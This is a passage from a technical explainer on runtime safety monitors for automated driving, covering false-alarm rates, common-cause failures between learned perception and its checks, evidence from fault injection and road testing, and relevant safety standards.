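The third example most closely resembles the failures of learned models. After overtaking, the car had to be 30 m ahead of its opponent before it could return to the inside line. The software fused detections from a neural network, a clustering algorithm and a radar. It missed the opponent several times while the opponent was still ahead, and several times it wrongly placed the opponent safely behind. A car that acted on a single reading would have merged too early.

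HALO allows the merge only if at least *n* of the last *k* distances exceed 30 m. In the recording, the readings became consistent at about 470 s, with the opponent some 53 m behind, and the merge was not safe until then. The rule filters out isolated errors, but a steady false reading would still pass. It also protects only this manoeuvre, so it doesn't apply if the software fails to detect an opponent ahead during normal driving.

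These examples show that the monitors can work on a full-size car, but not how often they do, because the engineers had too little track time for rigorous tests and report no rates of missed faults or unnecessary stops.

### Which check catches which failure

The table compares the checks described above. The Autoware column covers only the unbuilt deadline design, so Autoware may have checks that the column marks "not covered".

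| Failure | openpilot | Autoware's deadline design | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program stops | Timeout of ten periods | Missed deadline | Heartbeat, for six programs |
| A program slows down | Average rate | Missed deadline, if the delay is long enough | Only gaps longer than a timeout |
| Messages arrive regularly but late | No check described | Start time carried in the message | No check described |
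| A sensor repeats an old reading | No check described | Missed if the first program gives the reading a new time | No check described |
| A producer's own figures show that its data are poor | "Valid" flag; uncertainty about the car's speed | Not covered | Limits on standard deviation and covariance |
| A steering command is too strong | Limit in the panda | Not covered | Reduced to the maximum |
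| The perception software misses an obstacle ahead | The driver; on supported Teslas, also the car's own emergency braking | Not covered | No check described |
| A monitor crashes | No check described | Not covered | Two monitors watch each other |

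## How much safety does a check add, and what evidence shows it?

A check makes a vehicle safer when it catches a dangerous message in time, but less safe when it wrongly rejects a good message and makes the vehicle brake hard. Engineers need to know how often each happens. Both rates are hard to measure because dangerous messages are rare and the conditions that make the upstream component fail may also make the check fail.

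### Why most alarms are false

The motorway car's camera network sends 20 messages a second, or 72,000 an hour. A check that wrongly rejects one good message in 10,000 therefore raises about 7.2 false alarms an hour. If one message in a million is dangerously wrong and the check catches 99% of those, it also raises about 0.07 real alarms an hour, so only about one alarm in 100 is real.

Reacting to such an alarm makes sense only if ignoring a real failure would do at least 100 times as much harm as reacting needlessly. Releasing the accelerator for a moment easily meets this condition, but braking hard in dense traffic may not.

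Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the check then misses more errors. In the residual test described earlier, the difference between the measured and predicted distance had a standard deviation of 2 m. The values below show the trade-off when the network's distance is 10 m too long, assuming these differences follow a normal distribution.

| Largest residual accepted | False alarms | Chance of catching the 10 m error in one message |
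|---|---|---|
| 5.2 m | 720 an hour | 99% |
| 7.8 m | 7.2 an hour | 87% |
| 9.8 m | One every 14 hours | 54% |

An error of 20 m would almost always exceed all three thresholds. The right threshold therefore depends on the smallest error that can cause harm, which is larger when the vehicle ahead is 80 m away than when it is 25 m away.

### Three failures in a row

Waiting for three rejections in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, because images taken 50 ms apart are nearly identical. A shadow that triggers a false alarm in one image is usually still there in the next. At a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, three in a row will therefore occur more often than the once in 14 million hours calculated by assuming independence.

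The table keeps the overall rate at one false rejection in 10,000 messages and changes only how often one follows another.

| Chance that the next message is also a false rejection | Average time between runs of three or more |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 14 million hours |
| 20% | 4.3 hours |
| 50% | 1.1 hours |
| 80% | 1.1 hours |

At 80%, false rejections come in bursts that average five messages. There are 1.44 bursts an hour, and 64% of them last at least three messages, so the rule removes only about a third of the bursts. Waiting for ten rejections in a row would reduce the alarms to one every five hours but delay the reaction by 450 ms.

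Missed detections also persist across messages. If the check had an independent 99% chance of catching each wrong distance, an error that lasted one second would almost certainly trigger it. But a check that accepts one false distance because of the trailer's shape will probably accept the next 19 as well. Engineers should therefore count encounters, such as approaches to a trailer, rather than messages.

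### Failures that the producer and the check share

The rate at which dangerous failures get past a check is

producer's failure rate × chance that the check misses, given that the producer has failed.

If the camera network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the check misses 1% of those failures, a dangerous failure goes undetected once in 100,000 hours (0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per hour).

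The words "given that the producer has failed" matter a great deal. Suppose 30% of the failures come from a blind spot that the check shares, such as low sun shining into a camera that both use. The check misses all of these and 1% of the others, so its overall miss rate is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307.

The rate of undetected failures is now 0.000307 an hour, about 31 times the original rate. Even a check that caught every failure outside the blind spot would only reduce it to 0.0003 an hour. A blind spot accounting for 1% of the failures would double the original rate.

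A blind spot shared by the producer and its check is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes both fail. The cause may be physical, such as a shared camera, power supply or clock. It may also be a gap in shared training data, or a mistaken assumption that two teams took from the same specification.

Two programs can still fail together even when separate teams write them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs didn't fail independently. The paper concludes that engineers must measure independence on the actual pair of components and can't infer it from the fact that separate teams built them.

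Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the effect by the difficulty of the inputs. Some are hard for any program, so a failure of one program makes it more likely that the present input is hard and that the other will fail too. If A and B are the two programs, the chance that both fail is

*p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where *p*_A and *p*_B are their average failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are their failure probabilities on each kind of input. The covariance is positive when both find the same inputs hard.

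For example, suppose one image in ten is hard. The network fails on 1% of the hard images, the check misses 10% of those failures, and neither fails on easy images. Averaged over all images, the network's failure probability is 0.001 and the check's is 0.01, which gives a product of 0.00001. But both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of the images, ten times that product, even though their failures on hard images are independent.

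Littlewood and Rushby also describe a common-cause failure in an aircraft's fuel system. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the system gave control of the data bus to the one it judged healthier. Both had known faults, and the selected computer couldn't send anything on the bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps.

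A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to prevent false alarms. The same flawed test of whether the fuel computers were working disabled both the pumping and the warning. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

### When training makes a monitor less useful

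A check's miss rate can also change when developers retrain the producer, even if the check stays the same. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and the check was a conventional program that used lidar data to detect obstacles and brake.

The researchers saved five versions of the network during training. They combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds to make 2,400 test scenarios, and ran each version in all of them without the monitor. They then replayed each run exactly, with the monitor added, but let the monitor brake only in the last 2 s before the recorded crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard.

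The most revealing comparison is between the second and fifth versions.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes that the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
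| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, the later network was safer than the earlier one at every level of traffic, but with the monitor, it crashed more often than the earlier one. With twice as many vehicles, the later network had 26% fewer crashes alone and 18% more with the monitor. Combining the monitor's old success rate with the later network's crash rate would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km, but the actual average was 0.174.

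Training can halve the number of hazards the first network creates and still increase crashes. Suppose the network creates 80 easy hazards, of which the monitor handles 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which it handles 10%. That leaves 8 + 18 = 26 crashes. After training, the network creates only 20 easy hazards but 30 hard ones, which leaves 2 + 27 = 29 crashes.

If training had left the number of hard hazards at 20, the monitor's success rate would still have fallen, but there would have been only 20 crashes. A falling success rate is therefore not harmful in itself, because the car becomes more dangerous only when the increase in hazards that the monitor can't handle outweighs the safety gains elsewhere.

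The study shows that this can happen, but not how often. It followed one network through one course of training, and even the fifth version crashed about once every 2 to 3 km without the monitor. The increase in normal traffic was also small enough that it could be due to chance. The fifth version was still clearly better than the first, which had 0.228 crashes per km in normal traffic with the monitor.

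The monitor also raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of safe simulation steps, or one every 10 to 25 seconds at ten steps a second. The experiment left out any crashes that needless braking might cause, so it overstates the monitor's benefit.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the network and monitor together whenever the network changes. They also ask whether training the network on the monitor's alarms would make the effect worse. It plausibly could, because the network would learn to avoid the same hazards that the monitor detects.

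### A monitor that may be perfect

Dependence would matter much less if one of the two components never failed. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. Its required failure rate was at most one in 1,000 demands. A much simpler, hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor, and engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

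Applied to a producer and a monitor, the argument runs as follows.

1. A dangerous failure gets through only if the producer fails and the monitor misses it.
2. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so a miss means that the monitor is imperfect.
3. Engineers make the worst assumption, that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.
4. The chance of an undetected failure is then no higher than the chance that the producer fails and the monitor is imperfect.
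5. Perfection doesn't vary from one image to the next. Once both probabilities are known, learning that the monitor is imperfect gives no information about whether the producer will fail on this image, so engineers may multiply them.

This avoids the covariance, which is very hard to measure. But engineers don't know the two probabilities exactly, and one discovery can change their estimates of both. If the main system fails a test, they may suspect that the requirements were wrong for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for causes common to both, which gives a limit of

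*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B.

Here *P*_A is the estimated chance that the complex system fails on a demand, and *P*_B is the estimated chance that the simple one is imperfect. With *C* = 0.00001, *P*_A = 0.001 and *P*_B = 0.01, the result is about 0.00002. Reducing *P*_A and *P*_B to 0.0001 each would make their product a thousand times smaller, but the result would still be about 0.00001, nearly all of it from *C*.

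For a monitor, they use a similar sum: the rate of failures from shared mechanisms, plus the rate of the producer's other failures multiplied by the chance that the monitor is imperfect. In the blind-spot example, this is 0.0003 + 0.0007 × 0.01 = 0.000307 an hour, the same as before. But the 0.01 is now the chance that the monitor has any relevant fault at all, not the share of failures it misses.

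A check known to miss 1% of failures gets no credit under this argument, because it is certainly imperfect. That rules out learned monitors and most statistical thresholds. The stopping test described earlier is a better candidate, because it is short enough that engineers can try to prove it follows its rule. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise excludes machine learning from the parts that guard the safety limits in its example, because machine learning might make their behaviour unverifiable.

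Estimating the chance of imperfection is difficult too. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 0.01 down to 0.0001 credible for thoroughly verified software, but admit that engineers have no experience assessing such probabilities. In the later paper *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" component.

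A monitor can also fail because its rule is wrong, even if it applies the rule correctly. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. The aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees a second, a rate that a monitor treated as implausible and therefore as evidence that a data bus had failed. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the main instrument displays went blank for a while.

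### Fault injection

Engineers can calculate how often a checksum misses a random error, but they have to measure how well most other checks work. One way is fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce a fault and record what happens.

On the motorway car, engineers could freeze the camera image, delay messages by 200 ms, multiply every distance by 2.4 or delete the trailer from the object list. For each fault, they would record whether the check detected it, how long detection took and whether the car reacted within the fault-tolerant time interval. They can repeat these tests after every software update and include faults that might occur only once in years of driving.

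The detection rate measured by fault injection depends on the mix of faults injected. Suppose half are crashed programs, all of which the check detects, and half are wrong distances, of which it detects 60%. The check then detects 80% of the injected faults. If nine out of ten real failures are wrong distances and the rest are crashes, it will detect only 64% of failures on the road. Fault injection also can't measure how often each fault occurs in real use, or show how the check handles a fault that nobody thought of.

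What a test can show also depends on where engineers inject the fault. If they change the distance in the network's output, as in the simulations of *Perception Simplex* described earlier, the check still receives clean data from its own sensor. Such a test can show that the check reacts correctly, but it can't reveal whether the network and the check would fail together. To test for that, engineers have to simulate the cause, such as low sun or fog, in the data from every sensor it would affect.

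### Replay of recorded failures

Replay feeds recorded sensor data through the current software. The sensor noise and failures are real, so engineers can test whether a new check would have detected a past failure. They need to keep some recordings out of development, because a threshold tuned to catch ten known failures may still miss others.

Replaying recorded sensor data through new software can show when a check would first have raised an alarm, but not how the outcome would have changed. If the check had braked the car 2 s earlier, the camera images would have been different from then on, but the recording still shows the car at its old speed. Uber's replay after the Tempe crash has this limit. To estimate an outcome, engineers need a simulator that recalculates what the sensors would detect after the car brakes.

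Recordings of ordinary driving also provide an easy way to measure the false-alarm rate. Engineers can collect the same data on the road by running the check without connecting it to the brakes. At 7.2 false alarms an hour, 100 hours of driving would give about 720 examples to study.

### Road testing

Road testing includes causes of failure that nobody thought to inject, in their natural proportions. But failures are so rare that gathering strong evidence takes a very long time. If each trial has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Once that chance falls to 5%, engineers who have seen *n* straight successes can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. *R-BED* (2026) gives 29 failure-free trials for a rate of 0.10 and 2,995 for 0.001, and requires testers to choose the acceptable rate before they begin.

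If the camera network fails once in 1,000 hours, testing the check on real failures would take this long.

| Miss rate to rule out | Failures the check must catch without a miss | Driving needed to meet that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 29,000 hours |
| 1% or more | 299 | 299,000 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 3 million hours |

The target for the complete car is 0.00001 undetected failures an hour. Demonstrating this directly would take about 300,000 hours of driving without an undetected failure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need over four months, and would have to start again after any change that could affect the result.

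Combining the methods looks much faster. About 3,000 hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the network fails less than 0.001 times an hour, and detecting 299 faults without a miss would show with the same confidence that the check misses less than 1%. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" for combining such results. Engineers could then be 90% confident that the rate of undetected failures is below 0.00001 an hour.

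The combined method's estimate would be reliable only if the 299 injected faults represented the network's real failures. If they omit a shared blind spot behind 30% of those failures, the true rate could be 31 times higher. Terrosi and colleagues call the shortcut "illusory" because the mix of failures changes when developers retrain the network. Still, the method is useful for finding weak checks, and developers can use a few months of road data to test whether the injected faults resemble the real ones.

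### What standards ask of monitors

Car engineers often justify a monitor with decomposition, a method from ISO 26262. The standard's second edition, from 2018, rates safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, and uses "QM" where ordinary quality management is enough. Decomposition lets engineers divide one ASIL D requirement between two components in several ways.

| First component | Second component |
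|---|---|
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |
| QM | ASIL D |

Each component must be able to meet the safety requirement alone, and engineers must show that the two are sufficiently independent. In the last row, the first component could be a learned planner and the second a monitor that can stop the car. If the monitor uses the camera network's distance estimate, the network is part of the ASIL D function, and the requirement can no longer be divided this way.

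The levels set how rigorously engineers must develop each component. They aren't failure rates, so engineers can't multiply them. The standard's targets for random hardware failures still apply to the complete function.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that learned systems undermine three assumptions of traditional safety engineering: that a responsible human can act as a fallback, that the system's behaviour is predictable and testable, and that its operating environment is well defined. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses part of this problem for cars. It covers testing, system designs that control failures, and safety measures during operation, including renewed validation and approval after retraining. It also describes the evidence developers need for their safety argument.

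ISO PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO published it in December 2024 and gave it stage code 90.92 in February 2026, meaning it is due for revision. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a planned companion report on how to apply it, with work starting in June 2026.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument that links every safety claim to evidence. A developer who claims that a monitor catches 99% of failures must therefore support both that figure and the assumption of independence behind it. The standard doesn't set a maximum miss rate for all monitors. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites the 2023 third edition of UL 4600.

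In aviation, ASTM F3269 covers the switch to a trusted backup, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published separate guidance on machine learning. Under the second issue of its concept paper, from 2024, applicants decide whether their evidence about a model's training and explainability is sufficient. If it isn't, they need an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor. This guidance is not law, but in November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal requirements.

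The National Academies report concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training favours common situations over rare ones. It recommends that each component have its own detector for unfamiliar inputs, and that a separate team collect the test data. Engineers can estimate a detector's error rate by holding back some unfamiliar examples from training. That estimate is valid only if those examples represent what vehicles will meet later, which nobody can test before deployment. Developers therefore have to keep collecting unfamiliar cases from the road, retraining their models, and testing each new model with its detector.
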